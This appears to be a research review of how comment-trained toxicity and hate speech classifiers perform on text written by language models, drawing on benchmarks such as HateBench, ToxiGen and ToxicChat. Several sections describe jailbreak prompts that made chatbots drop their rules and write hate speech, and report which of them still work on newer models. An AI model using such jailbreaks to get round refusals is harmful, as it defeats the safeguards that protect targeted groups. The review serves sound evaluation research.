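Comparing the invented statements with each other is cleaner, because a single version of GPT-3 wrote all of them from one template. Zheng and colleagues grouped the statements by topic and tone, and the ordinary classifier's loss varied considerably between groups whose prompts differed by only a few words. This supports their argument that no single error rate applies to generated text, even when it all comes from one model.

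All the text still came from GPT-3 and from prompts meant to provoke, and every classifier they trained was a version of BERT. Results for one generator may not carry over to another. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured an F1 of 0.93 for Perspective on hate speech data written by GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on data written by GPT-4. The provocative prompts probably produced a far higher share of toxic texts than ordinary users would see, so the scores are a poor guide to precision in everyday use.

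### Invariant learning on generated text

Zheng and colleagues knew how to split the comments when they had planted the clues themselves. Nobody knows in advance which clues will mislead a classifier on GPT-3's text, so for that test the researchers tried splitting the comments into two environments by date, by the number of identity groups mentioned, and at random as a control.

They also proposed their own method, Environments via Negativa (EVIAN). It damages each comment, for example by scrambling the word order, to remove the real evidence of toxicity and leave only misleading clues. It then trains a simple model to predict toxicity from what is left and sorts the comments by that model's predictions, so that comments in the same group should contain misleading clues of similar strength. Another version discards the text and uses only labels, such as which groups of people the comment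 mentions and whether it is sexually explicit.

They combined these splits with V-REx and two other penalties, MMD and CORAL, which make BERT's internal representations of comments from different environments more similar. They chose β in two ways.

In the realistic version, the researchers used only comments. They divided the comments into three environments, held out the middle one, and chose the β that worked best on it. None of the combinations then improved significantly on the ordinary classifier. The best F1 scores were 0.57 on the continuations and 0.19 on the invented statements, compared with 0.54 and 0.16 for the ordinary classifier. This is unsurprising, because a β that works well on held-out comments need not work on GPT-3's text. The environments may have been the larger problem, since comments from earlier and later dates on the same platform probably contain much the same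 misleading clues. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work on other language tasks, where invariant learning helped mainly when researchers designed the environments around a known bias.

In the other version, they used half of the labelled GPT-3 texts to choose β and tested on the remaining half. The continuations again showed no significant gain. On the invented statements, V-REx with the metadata version of EVIAN reduced the average loss from 1.02 to 0.69 and the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.21. (The figures for the ordinary classifier differ slightly from those in the table because the test half is smaller.)

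This improvement is statistically significant, as Zheng and colleagues report, but a classifier that answered 50% every time would also get a loss of 0.69. The method mostly made BERT less confident in its wrong answers. BERT hardly got better at finding toxic statements, since its F1 score rose from 0.14 to 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five training runs. The best F1 for any combination was 0.22.

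Choosing β this way took a few hundred human labels for the text the classifier was going to judge. Someone with those labels could also use them to adjust the threshold or train the classifier further, and either might help more than choosing β.

### Retraining on generated text

Fine-tuning a classifier on generated text can have a large effect, at least when the test text comes from the same source. *ToxiGen* used GPT-3 to write more than 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless, and almost none with slurs or swear words. It fine-tuned two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on these statements. It tested them on 792 further statements that people had rated, and on three collections of text written by people. The table gives the AUC before and after fine-tuning.

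| Test data | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 statements rated by people | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

Before retraining, both classifiers were hardly better than chance on GPT-3's statements. Afterwards, they ranked almost all of them correctly. Their scores on text written by people improved much less, by 0.05 to 0.19.

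Nobody checked the training labels by hand. A statement counted as toxic if its prompt consisted of toxic examples. In a sample that people did check, only 68% of the statements from toxic prompts were toxic, and only 40% when the researchers used ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards text that a classifier gets wrong. HateBERT scored 0.96 against human judgements despite this noise. But GPT-3 produced both the training and test statements from the same kinds of prompt, so part of the gain may come from regularities in how it writes after a toxic prompt, which would not help with another model's text. The smaller gains on human-written collections are consistent with this, but those collections differ in many other ways too.

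Using *ToxiGen*'s result to correct a comment-trained classifier today would require knowing whether the gain carries over to newer models, but recent work has mostly studied other questions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, still presents the 2022 data set as a leading example of machine-generated training data for toxicity. *ToxiGAN* (2026) adds generated toxic texts to the training data of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and finds that they can be as useful as real labelled data when such data are scarce. But it tests the classifiers on existing hate speech collections, so the results show whether generated text helps a classifier judge people's writing, not a model's.

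Generated toxic text may also be too repetitive to train on. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen produce toxic counterparts of neutral sentences, then used the pairs to train models that rewrite toxic text politely. These models did up to 30% worse than models trained on toxic text written by people, because the generated insults came from a small, repetitive vocabulary. A classifier trained on such text could learn to recognise those few insults and still miss the polite hostility that Perspective scored too low in the GPT-3 statements. *ToxiGen* avoided this problem by asking for hostile statements without obvious insults, which are also the kind that comment-trained classifiers judged least accurately.

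## Hand-labelled hate speech from several language models

Zheng and colleagues took all their generated text from GPT-3. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about the same 34 groups of people. They labelled the texts by hand and ran eight hate speech detectors on them, including Perspective and two versions of Detoxify.

Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. Shen and colleagues follow the United Nations definition, which covers attacks and "pejorative or discriminatory language" aimed at people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. Calling someone an idiot for losing a chess game is toxic, but it isn't hate speech. The researchers therefore used the "identity attack" scores that Perspective and Detoxify produce alongside their toxicity scores. In Detoxify, a single model trained on the same comments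 produces both scores. The results are good evidence about comment-trained classifiers, but the researchers did not test the toxicity scores.

### Prompts and labels

Each model received six short requests about each group. Three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, and three for something good, something positive or just "something". Each model received every request three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which tell the model to play a chatbot with no ethical rules. This produced 1,836 texts per model and 11,016 in all.

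Three of the researchers labelled the texts as hate, non-hate or not applicable, meaning the model had refused. Two of them judged each text, and the third also judged it if they disagreed. Without the 3,178 refusals, the set has 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 (46%) are labelled as hate.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.846, compared with 0.49 among DeepMind's raters. But the 0.846 includes refusals, which are easy to recognise and made up 29% of the texts, so agreement on the remaining texts was probably lower. Three colleagues who specialise in hate speech may also agree with each other more than members of the public would. Agreement was lower for two of the older models, Dolly2 (0.714) and OPT (0.610).

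The two jailbreak prompts produced 91% of the hateful texts. Both instruct the model to use at least two swear words per sentence and to insult the user. Most of the hate speech is therefore explicit, and many of the harmless texts contain swearing too.

### Scores by model

Over the whole set, Perspective had a macro F1 of 0.821, Detoxify's "original" model 0.782 and its "unbiased" model 0.730. The best of the eight was TweetHate, which was trained on 13 collections of labelled tweets and reached 0.864. The table gives macro F1 for the comment-trained classifiers on each model's text and on a set of human posts.

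| Written by | Share hateful | Perspective | Detoxify original | Detoxify unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.885 | 0.835 | 0.784 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.855 | 0.844 | 0.759 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.809 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.715 | 0.741 | 0.706 |
| People | not given | 0.679 | 0.595 | 0.543 |

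Perspective's overall precision was 0.774 and its recall 0.867 on 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts, so it flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of the texts had been hateful and these error rates had stayed the same, fewer than 4% of its flags would have been correct. In ordinary use it would flag a smaller share of harmless texts, because most of them would not be full of swearing. The scores are useful for comparing detectors on a difficult mixture, but they don't predict precision on a deployed chatbot's output.

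Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026. They ran Perspective on the same 7,838 texts and got an F1 of 0.819, almost the same as before. Their scores for individual models look quite different at first, with F1 rising from 0.878 to 0.933 on GPT-3.5's text and falling from 0.715 to 0.593 on OPT's.

Most of these differences come from how the two teams calculated F1. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, while the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report match an F1 for hateful texts alone. The F1 for hateful texts tends to be higher where hate speech is common, as in GPT-3.5's text, and lower where it is rare, as in OPT's. For five of the six models, the same set of predictions could produce both teams' figures for Perspective.

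The exception is Baichuan2, where Perspective's F1 fell from 0.855 to 0.709. These figures cannot both be right for the same set of predictions, because the F1 for harmless texts would have to be slightly above 1. Six of the other seven detectors also scored lower on Baichuan2's text, while Detoxify's "unbiased" model stayed level, at 0.762 against 0.759. Becker and colleagues do not explain the drops.

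### The drop on GPT-4's text

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, and suggest that existing detectors cannot identify hate speech from models with better writing abilities and larger vocabularies. Their own figures for Perspective, however, suggest the opposite.

They report that Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so it wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts. With that many false positives, its macro F1 could reach 0.621 only if it missed about 7 of GPT-4's 321 hateful texts. Its recall was therefore about 98% on GPT-4's text, compared with about 94% on GPT-3.5's. The F1 for GPT-4's hateful texts alone is 0.613, the same figure Becker and colleagues found.

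Perspective's macro F1 fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's. Some of the drop comes from the different shares of hateful text in the two sets. If Perspective had made errors at the same rates on both, its macro F1 on GPT-4's text would have been about 0.84. The rest of the drop comes from false positives.

The jailbreak prompts probably caused many of the false positives. They demanded foul language, and GPT-4 seems to have kept it while writing far less hate speech than GPT-3.5. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One harmless GPT-4 text praises women's multitasking but contains three swear words in two sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079 hateful texts, although only 918 of the requests asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, so at least 161 of the hateful texts were replies to friendly or neutral requests.

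Shen and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's text is harder to read and has a more varied vocabulary. This could make a detector miss hate speech, but Perspective missed almost none. GPT-4's replies without a jailbreak prompt might not cause the same problem.

Uncertain labels may help explain Perspective's score of 0.715 on OPT's text, its second-lowest for any model. The human labellers agreed least about this text, and even a very good detector will seem to make mistakes when labels are uncertain. Disagreement can't explain the result for GPT-4, whose texts had the highest agreement, with an alpha of 0.961.

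### Generated text and human posts

In HateBench, detectors trained on human text performed better on a language model's text than on human posts in 46 of 48 comparisons, each pairing one detector with one model. The exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4's text and TweetHate on OPT's. This suggests that a change of writer is not enough to make a classifier unreliable.

Detoxify's "original" model had an F1 of 0.898 on the Wikipedia comments used to train it. Its F1 was only 0.737 on a separate test set of Wikipedia comments, slightly below its 0.782 on generated text. Perspective reached 0.862 on another part of the Wikipedia data, but Shen and colleagues suspect it may have been trained on that part.

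Shen and colleagues looked for an explanation by plotting 1,000 texts from each source with t-SNE, a method that arranges texts on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The human posts were more scattered than the generated texts and partly overlapped with them. The researchers suggest that this overlap is why detectors can work on generated text without being trained on it. The overlap could explain why the detectors did no worse on generated text than on human posts, but not why they did better.

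One possible reason is that the generated hate speech was easier to recognise. The prompts called for hateful statements about a named group, often with insults and swear words. People posting online may leave the group unnamed, use coded language, or reply to something that is not included in the detector's input. Perspective's low scores for the polite hostility in Zheng and colleagues' invented statements fit this explanation.

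The two sets also have different kinds of labels. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the collection of the human posts, 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. More than 11,000 American crowd workers answered ten questions about the comments, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. A statistical model combined the answers into one score per comment and corrected for how strict each worker was. The scale runs from supportive comments through neutral ones to calls for genocide.

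Calculating a detector's F1 requires yes-or-no labels, so someone has to convert this scale, or one of the ten answers, into hate and non-hate. Shen and colleagues don't say how they did this for the 39,565 comments they used. The choice matters. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts the data, a user asked why "white people are trash" had the same label, "no", on the hate speech question as a compliment about a Kenyan woman's looks. The reply recommended using the continuous score instead, which was 0.46 for one of the two comments. "White people are trash" would clearly count as hate speech under the definition that Shen and colleagues used for generated text.

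Kennedy and colleagues also compared their scale with two of Jigsaw's scores. The correlation was 0.655 for toxicity but only 0.423 for identity attack, the score used in HateBench. Both correlations would probably be higher if the scale only separated hateful posts from harmless ones, since neither score was designed to tell a neutral comment from a supportive one. Still, the toxicity score might have done better than 0.679 on the human posts. It might well have done worse on GPT-4's text, because any kind of rudeness raises it.

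The share of hateful posts could account for much of the gap. Suppose Perspective had the same error rates on human posts as on generated text, with a recall of 0.867 and 22% of harmless texts flagged. If 11.5% of the human posts were hateful, its macro F1 would be 0.68 and its F1 for hateful posts alone 0.49. Shen and colleagues found a macro F1 of 0.679, and Becker and colleagues found an F1 of 0.484 for hateful posts alone.

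But the real share of hateful posts may be higher than 11.5%, because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected extra comments that seemed likely to be hateful or supportive. If a quarter of the posts were hateful, and both teams' scores came from the same predictions, Perspective would have caught only 38% of the hateful posts while flagging 6% of the harmless ones. It would have missed much more human hate speech than generated hate speech. The two F1 scores aren't enough to tell which share is right, but the published labels and Perspective's score for each post would be.

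Becker and colleagues describe their scores on human posts as significantly worse than the original scores. For Perspective, at least, the drop from 0.679 to 0.484 may be due entirely to the different F1 calculation. Both teams found that Perspective did worse on human posts than on generated text overall, so that result is solid for these two data sets. It doesn't show that the same hateful message would be easier to detect if a machine had written it.

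### Sensitivity to the threshold

Shen and colleagues' paper does not give the score thresholds it used to classify text as hateful. Becker and colleagues worked them out from the published predictions, using the lowest score each detector gave to a text it classified as hateful and the highest it gave to one it classified as harmless. For Perspective, the code published with HateBench uses 0.356, well below the 0.7 or 0.9 that Jigsaw suggests to social scientists.

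For their own evaluation, Becker and colleagues tried every threshold and kept the one with the highest F1. Perspective's F1 peaked and then fell on both sides, so the choice of threshold mattered a lot. F1 for Detoxify's two models stayed about the same across a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that few texts received a middling score. Two other detectors, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, lost most of their accuracy outside a narrow range of thresholds.

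Perspective's score of about 0.82 therefore shows how well it can do with a threshold suited to these texts. Choosing one threshold from thousands of labelled texts carries little risk of overfitting, but most users have no labels for the text they want to score. The best threshold also depends on the share of hateful text, which was 46% here and would be far lower in everyday chatbot use.

The best threshold probably also depends on which model wrote the text. On GPT-4's text, Perspective caught nearly all the hate speech but also flagged over half of the harmless texts, so a higher threshold would probably have helped. Zheng and colleagues' invented statements needed a lower one, though for the toxicity score rather than the identity attack score. Adjusting a classifier to one kind of generated text can make it worse on another.

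Becker and colleagues' new thresholds also changed some results for particular groups, most of all for texts about gay people, where nearly every detector now produced many false positives. Groups were already hard to compare because the share of hateful texts in the original data ranges from 34% for bisexual people to 62% for men.

The thresholds don't explain everything that changed. Recall for Detoxify's "unbiased" model rose from 0.760 to 0.917 and its accuracy from 0.731 to 0.801. Judging from the figures, the model caught about 570 more hateful texts and flagged only about 17 more harmless ones. A lower threshold would also raise recall, but it would normally flag many more harmless texts than that. Becker and colleagues attribute the better Detoxify results to updated models. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, or different outputs from it, such as toxicity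 instead of identity attack.

### Newer models that refused

Becker and colleagues also sent the original prompts to the six models again, and to GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, and a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. A language model labelled most of the new texts, so these labels are less reliable than the original ones. The table shows how many texts each of the OpenAI models and Mistral produced.

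| Model | Hateful | Harmless | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original study | 1,079 | 422 | 335 |
| GPT-3.5, replication | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4, original study | 321 | 726 | 789 |
| GPT-4, replication | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

Only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS seem to have refused almost everything except the 306 friendly or neutral requests that had no jailbreak prompt. The two models wrote 315 and 316 harmless texts, which is close to that number.

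Without hateful texts from these models, nobody can measure how much of their hate speech a detector would catch. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors do significantly worse on newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the conclusion rests on the original texts, where the problem was false positives. For GPT-5, an F1 for hateful texts is either zero or undefined, however good the detector is. Researchers could still count how many of these models' harmless texts a detector flags, which is also the more useful figure for a model that rarely writes anything hateful, but Becker and colleagues do not report it separately for each model.

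The models that refused may still be able to write hate speech, since the tests used only two old jailbreak prompts and a few blunt requests. Mistral's model wrote more hate speech than any other in the new set. Most of the hateful texts came from it and the older open models, so Perspective's F1 of 0.835 on the new set mainly reflects its performance on small models that readily write abuse. Neither team tested a model released in 2026.

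### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

HateBench's labellers knew that language models had written the texts, while Kennedy and colleagues' crowd workers rated comments from social media. If readers judge text more strictly or leniently when they know a machine wrote it, this could also affect the comparison between generated text and human posts. The most direct evidence on this comes from the human ratings of the 792 test statements in *ToxiGen*.

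Three crowd workers with experience of rating toxic language judged each statement. They first guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how harmful it would seem to anyone if an AI had written it, and again if a person had. The two ratings did not differ significantly.

Three of the four published examples got the same average rating for an AI author as for a human one. The fourth, a remark that an article on LGBTQ+ issues need not mention trans people, averaged 4.0 if an AI had written it and 4.3 if a person had.

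This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person answered both questions, one right after the other. Someone who has just rated a statement 4 will probably rate it 4 again unless there is a clear reason not to. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought a person was the author (92.9% for toxic statements and 90.2% for harmless ones), so they had to imagine an AI author. The researchers also classified statements by the higher of the two ratings, so a statement counted as toxic if it seemed harmful from either author.

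Studies that compare text labelled as human or AI-written avoid this problem, but they have looked at quality instead of harm, and their results conflict. In two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice the same whether they believed an AI or a person had written it. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) swapped the labels on rephrased, summarised and persuasive text and found a bias against text labelled as AI-written, though raters had little preference without labels. Readers with this bias might also judge an offensive joke more harshly if they think an AI wrote it, but neither study tested that.

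Almost none of the statements in *ToxiGen* contain slurs or swear words, which makes its ratings a useful contrast with HateBench's. Agreement was lower than in HateBench, with an alpha of 0.64, and all three raters gave the same verdict on only 55% of the statements. They judged 30% harmful and 4% ambiguous. In another sample, they called a message thanking MGTOW harmless, probably because they did not know the name of the movement, which the researchers describe as misogynistic. Human raters, like classifiers, can therefore miss coded hostility.

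Detectors also did worse on these statements. Even on the ones that GPT-3 wrote without being steered against a classifier, HateBERT had an AUC of only 0.72 before retraining, and RoBERTa 0.65. These figures can't be compared directly with Perspective's, because neither model was trained on Jigsaw's comments and AUC is not comparable with F1. But they suggest that detectors' high scores on HateBench depend on how openly its texts express hatred, and that a language model writing politely about the same groups could produce hate speech that detectors often miss.

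## Chat conversations, and language models used as raters

DeepMind's raters judged continuations and HateBench's labellers judged short statements about groups of people, but most users of language models read chat replies. Forum users usually state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, so a harmful message can look like a friendly request. The reply is often long and polite whatever it contains, and some classifiers truncate long texts. If a chatbot politely explains how to harass a colleague, the harm is in what the user asked for, and a classifier that learned from rude comments has little to detect.

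For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave language models 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics and collected more than 7,000 human judgements of whether a reply fulfilled the request. A reply that gives real help counts as fulfilment even if it opens with an apology, and one that opens with "Sure" but offers no help counts as a refusal. These labels measure safety, whereas Perspective was built to measure toxicity in comments. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports that Perspective is better at finding explicit toxicity, while Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta made for chats, is better at finding subtly unsafe text. Some of a comment-trained classifier's apparent mistakes on chat data therefore come from testing it against labels for something it wasn't trained to detect.

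### ToxicChat labels the user's message

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test on real chats. It uses messages that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Only the first message of each conversation was used and labelled as toxic or not, and the chatbot's replies were not labelled. *ToxicChat* therefore shows how classifiers handle what people write to a chatbot, and gives only indirect evidence about how they handle generated text.

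Four researchers labelled the messages. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96% of the time and found 7.2% toxic. To save work, they then treated any message that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading it. In the trial, this rule would have removed about 60% of the messages and missed one of 48 toxic ones. The finished set has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are toxic. It includes jailbreaks, such as a request that Vicuna pretend to be an unrestricted bot.

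The table gives results on the half of the data that Lin and colleagues kept for testing.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

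Perspective's figures are consistent with it flagging 11 messages, 10 of them correctly, in a test set with about 366 toxic messages. HateBERT instead flagged most messages, with slightly lower precision than random flagging would have achieved.

Much of Perspective's failure comes from the threshold. Its ranking was informative, since nearly all the toxic messages in the trial scored above 0.04. But at that cut-off only about one flagged message in six was toxic, and Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless messages well. Meta's *llamaguard-7b*, the description published with Llama Guard, reports an area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat of 0.532 for Perspective and 0.626 for Llama Guard. This measure needs no threshold, and a random ranking would score about 0.07, the share of toxic messages. The comparison is slightly biased toward Perspective,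 because messages it scored very low were automatically counted as harmless.

### The same model with different training data

Lin and colleagues also trained the same model, RoBERTa, on several data sets in turn and tested each version on ToxicChat. Because the model stays the same, this is the cleanest available test of how much worse a classifier does on chat data when it is trained on comments.

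| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| *ToxiGen* | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ConvAbuse, conversations with three older chatbots | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The test set had about 366 toxic messages. The version trained on Jigsaw's comments made about 350 mistakes, and the version trained on ToxicChat made about 195, or 44% fewer. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the habits of the same four labellers, so 44% is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the share of mistakes caused by training on comments.

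The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are Perspective's own scores, so the version trained on that data set was presumably learning to imitate Perspective. Yet its F1 was 0.48, while Perspective's was 0.05. A lower cut-off and a more even mix of scores in the training data would explain most of that difference.

In a further test, RoBERTa used only Vicuna's reply to predict whether the user's message was toxic. It reached an F1 of 0.63, probably because an apology or a refusal suggests that the request was toxic. With both the message and the reply, the F1 was 0.73, against 0.72 with the message alone. Neither result shows whether a classifier can detect toxic replies.

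### Labelled replies

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats classifying the user's prompt and classifying the model's reply as separate tasks. On Meta's own test set, measured without a threshold, Perspective scored 0.728 on prompts and 0.699 on replies, while Llama Guard scored 0.945 and 0.953. Perspective was about as accurate on replies as on prompts. Llama Guard's lead is harder to interpret because it was trained on Meta's categories and Perspective was not, and Meta itself warns that the comparison is not exactly like with like.

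Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, a paper about keeping chatbots from learning toxicity from their training data, compared detectors on larger sets. Each item is a short conversation and the response to it, and the labels come from earlier collections. The researchers built two groups of toxic items:

- 12,000 offensive ones, drawn from Reddit posts with their first comments, from conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots, and from a collection on dialogue safety
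- 2,200 whose harm is hard to see without the context, because the response agrees with a toxic message, voices a biased opinion or ignores a sign of danger such as talk of self-harm

They added equal numbers of harmless items from PersonaChat, in which crowd workers chat with each other in assigned roles, so people wrote much of this text.

| Detector | Offensive: precision | Offensive: recall | Offensive: F1 | Context-dependent: precision | Context-dependent: recall | Context-dependent: F1 |
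|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 13 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Perspective averaged 70% F1 and missed almost half of the toxic items. In the second group, it caught 84% of responses that agreed with a toxic message, 51% of biased opinions and 20% of responses that ignored a risk. A response that ignores a risk, such as a cheerful answer to someone in despair, can contain nothing that a comment moderator would remove. OpenAI's service also did badly on ignored risk, catching 37% of those responses, but it caught 84% of the biased opinions.

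The near-perfect precision is weak evidence of precision in ordinary use, because friendly small talk between crowd workers is about the easiest harmless text to classify. Half the test items are toxic, which also favours detectors that flag a lot. Perspective flagged 0.4% of the harmless items in the offensive test, and LLaMA-2-Chat flagged 2.1%. If both kept their error rates on a collection where 1% of items were toxic, Perspective's F1 would be about 0.55 and LLaMA-2-Chat's about 0.44. LLaMA-2-Chat finds more of the toxic items, but when toxicity is rare, its extra false positives could outweigh that advantage unless someone raised its threshold.

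Cheruvu and colleagues used the chatbot LLaMA-2-Chat without training it further for this task. They showed it the conversation, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and counted the item as toxic if "no" was at least as probable as "yes". They relied on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML, which lack that training, had F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.61 on the offensive items, both lower than Perspective's.

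### Language models as raters of generated text

A language model that rates text from written instructions is usually called a judge. Judges are trained on far more kinds of writing than comment-trained classifiers, so comparing the two on the same texts can help show whether a classifier's errors come from its comment training or from the difficulty of the task. Comment training is a likely cause if a judge agrees with people and Perspective does not, but the text may be hard to label if both disagree with people.

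In their replication of HateBench, Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the 7,838 texts that the original team had labelled by hand. It matched 86.4% of the human labels, and its F1 for hate speech was 0.865, compared with 0.819 for Perspective. TweetHate, the best detector in the original study, had done as well as GPT-5-mini. Most of GPT-5-mini's errors were false alarms, with 748 harmless texts labelled hateful and 270 hateful texts labelled harmless. It made 1,066 errors in all, about a quarter fewer than the roughly 1,400 implied by Perspective's precision and recall, even though Perspective's threshold had been chosen to suit these texts.

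Which of the two agreed more with the human labels appears to depend on the source of the text. On GPT-4's texts, where the human labels were most reliable, Perspective got about 38% wrong and GPT-5-mini 17%. On OPT's texts, where the labels were least reliable, GPT-5-mini disagreed with them on 29%, while Perspective's two published F1 scores imply errors on about 23%. Training on web comments seems to explain much of the trouble with GPT-4's swearing, but little of that with OPT's muddled prose.

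GPT-5-mini's F1 also varied by the group a text was about, from 0.75 for Asian people and 0.76 for Black people to 0.96 for Christians. The share of hateful texts differs between groups, which would spread the F1 from about 0.81 to 0.91 even if error rates were the same for every group. The actual spread is wider, so the judge's error rates probably differ between groups.

### People, judges and classifiers on the same sentences

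The most direct comparison is by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They had Grok 4.1, a model xAI released in November 2025, write short sentences ranging from harmless to hateful, and left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). Ten language models then rated 521 of the sentences under several sets of instructions. Perspective and Detoxify scored the same sentences, and the researchers converted those scores from a 0–1 range to the 1–7 scale.

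The language-model judges' ratings were on average 0.61 points away from the human average, compared with 0.97 for Perspective and 1.31 for Detoxify. The judges' error was 0.68 points with brief instructions and no examples, still lower than Perspective's, and 0.50 with detailed instructions that included examples. None of the judges was a Grok model, so none could have favoured its own writing.

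People agreed fairly well about these sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68. By the rough formulas applied earlier to DeepMind's ratings, one more person's ratings would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of the others. The judges' alpha against the human average was 0.91 or more, so they predicted the average opinion better than a single person probably would.

Almost all of Perspective's error came from scoring sentences too low. Its scores were 0.82 points below the human ratings on average, and its total error was 0.97. This fits its low scores for the polite hostility in Zheng and colleagues' invented statements, since many of Grok's milder sentences seem to have been stereotypes without insults. But part of the shortfall may come from converting Perspective's scores to the seven-point human scale. A human rating of 3 means "noticeable negativity or mild stereotyping".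 If few people would call such a sentence toxic outright, a Perspective score of 0.05 is right by Perspective's own definition, yet it converts to 1.3 and counts as an error of 1.7. The researchers could have fitted the classifiers' scores to the human scale using the 79 sentences they had set aside as examples for the judges. Without that step, the comparison shows that Perspective's raw scores are a poor measure of how toxic a sentence seems, but not how well Perspective ranks sentences by toxicity.

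### How much is the task itself

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) found that language models significantly outperformed existing toxicity classifiers on human-written comments too, in a test of five models on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. Some of their advantage on generated text therefore comes from being better models, and would exist without any distribution shift. Even so, GPT-3.5, the most balanced of the five, matched the human labels on only 73% of comments, and larger models of the time were hardly better.

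Judges also share some of Perspective's blind spots. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of prompts and completions in 28 languages, starting from 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts items, and had ten language models rate the texts. GPT-4 wrote the toxic completions, and the translators wrote the harmless ones. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults, but were poor at spotting bias and microaggressions, and none came close to the human raters' level of agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.62, which counts large differences in rating more heavily than small ones). So polite hostility is also hard for models that never trained on Jigsaw's labels. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 2026 judges that rated Grok's sentences may well do better on such texts.

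People disagree about toxicity more than about related categories. *XDecideBench* (2026) compared the RTP-LX labels for 200 English items with the labels for their versions in 37 other languages and regional varieties. The toxicity ratings matched exactly in 46% of pairs, the lowest share among eight categories, and differed by at least two levels in 17%. Toxicity had five levels and the other categories three, which makes exact matches rarer, and the translators had adapted some items to local culture. Still, each rating is the median of three people's ratings, and a classifier could look noticeably better or worse when tested against a different panel.

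Moving away from training on web comments removed a quarter of the errors on HateBench, 37% of the average error on Grok's sentences (with judges in place of Perspective) and 44% of the errors on ToxicChat. The three figures use different measures, and the first two reflect a stronger model as well as different training data. More than half of the error remained in every case. Training on comments appears to matter most for requests to chatbots and for harmless text full of swearing, and less for text that people themselves disagree about.

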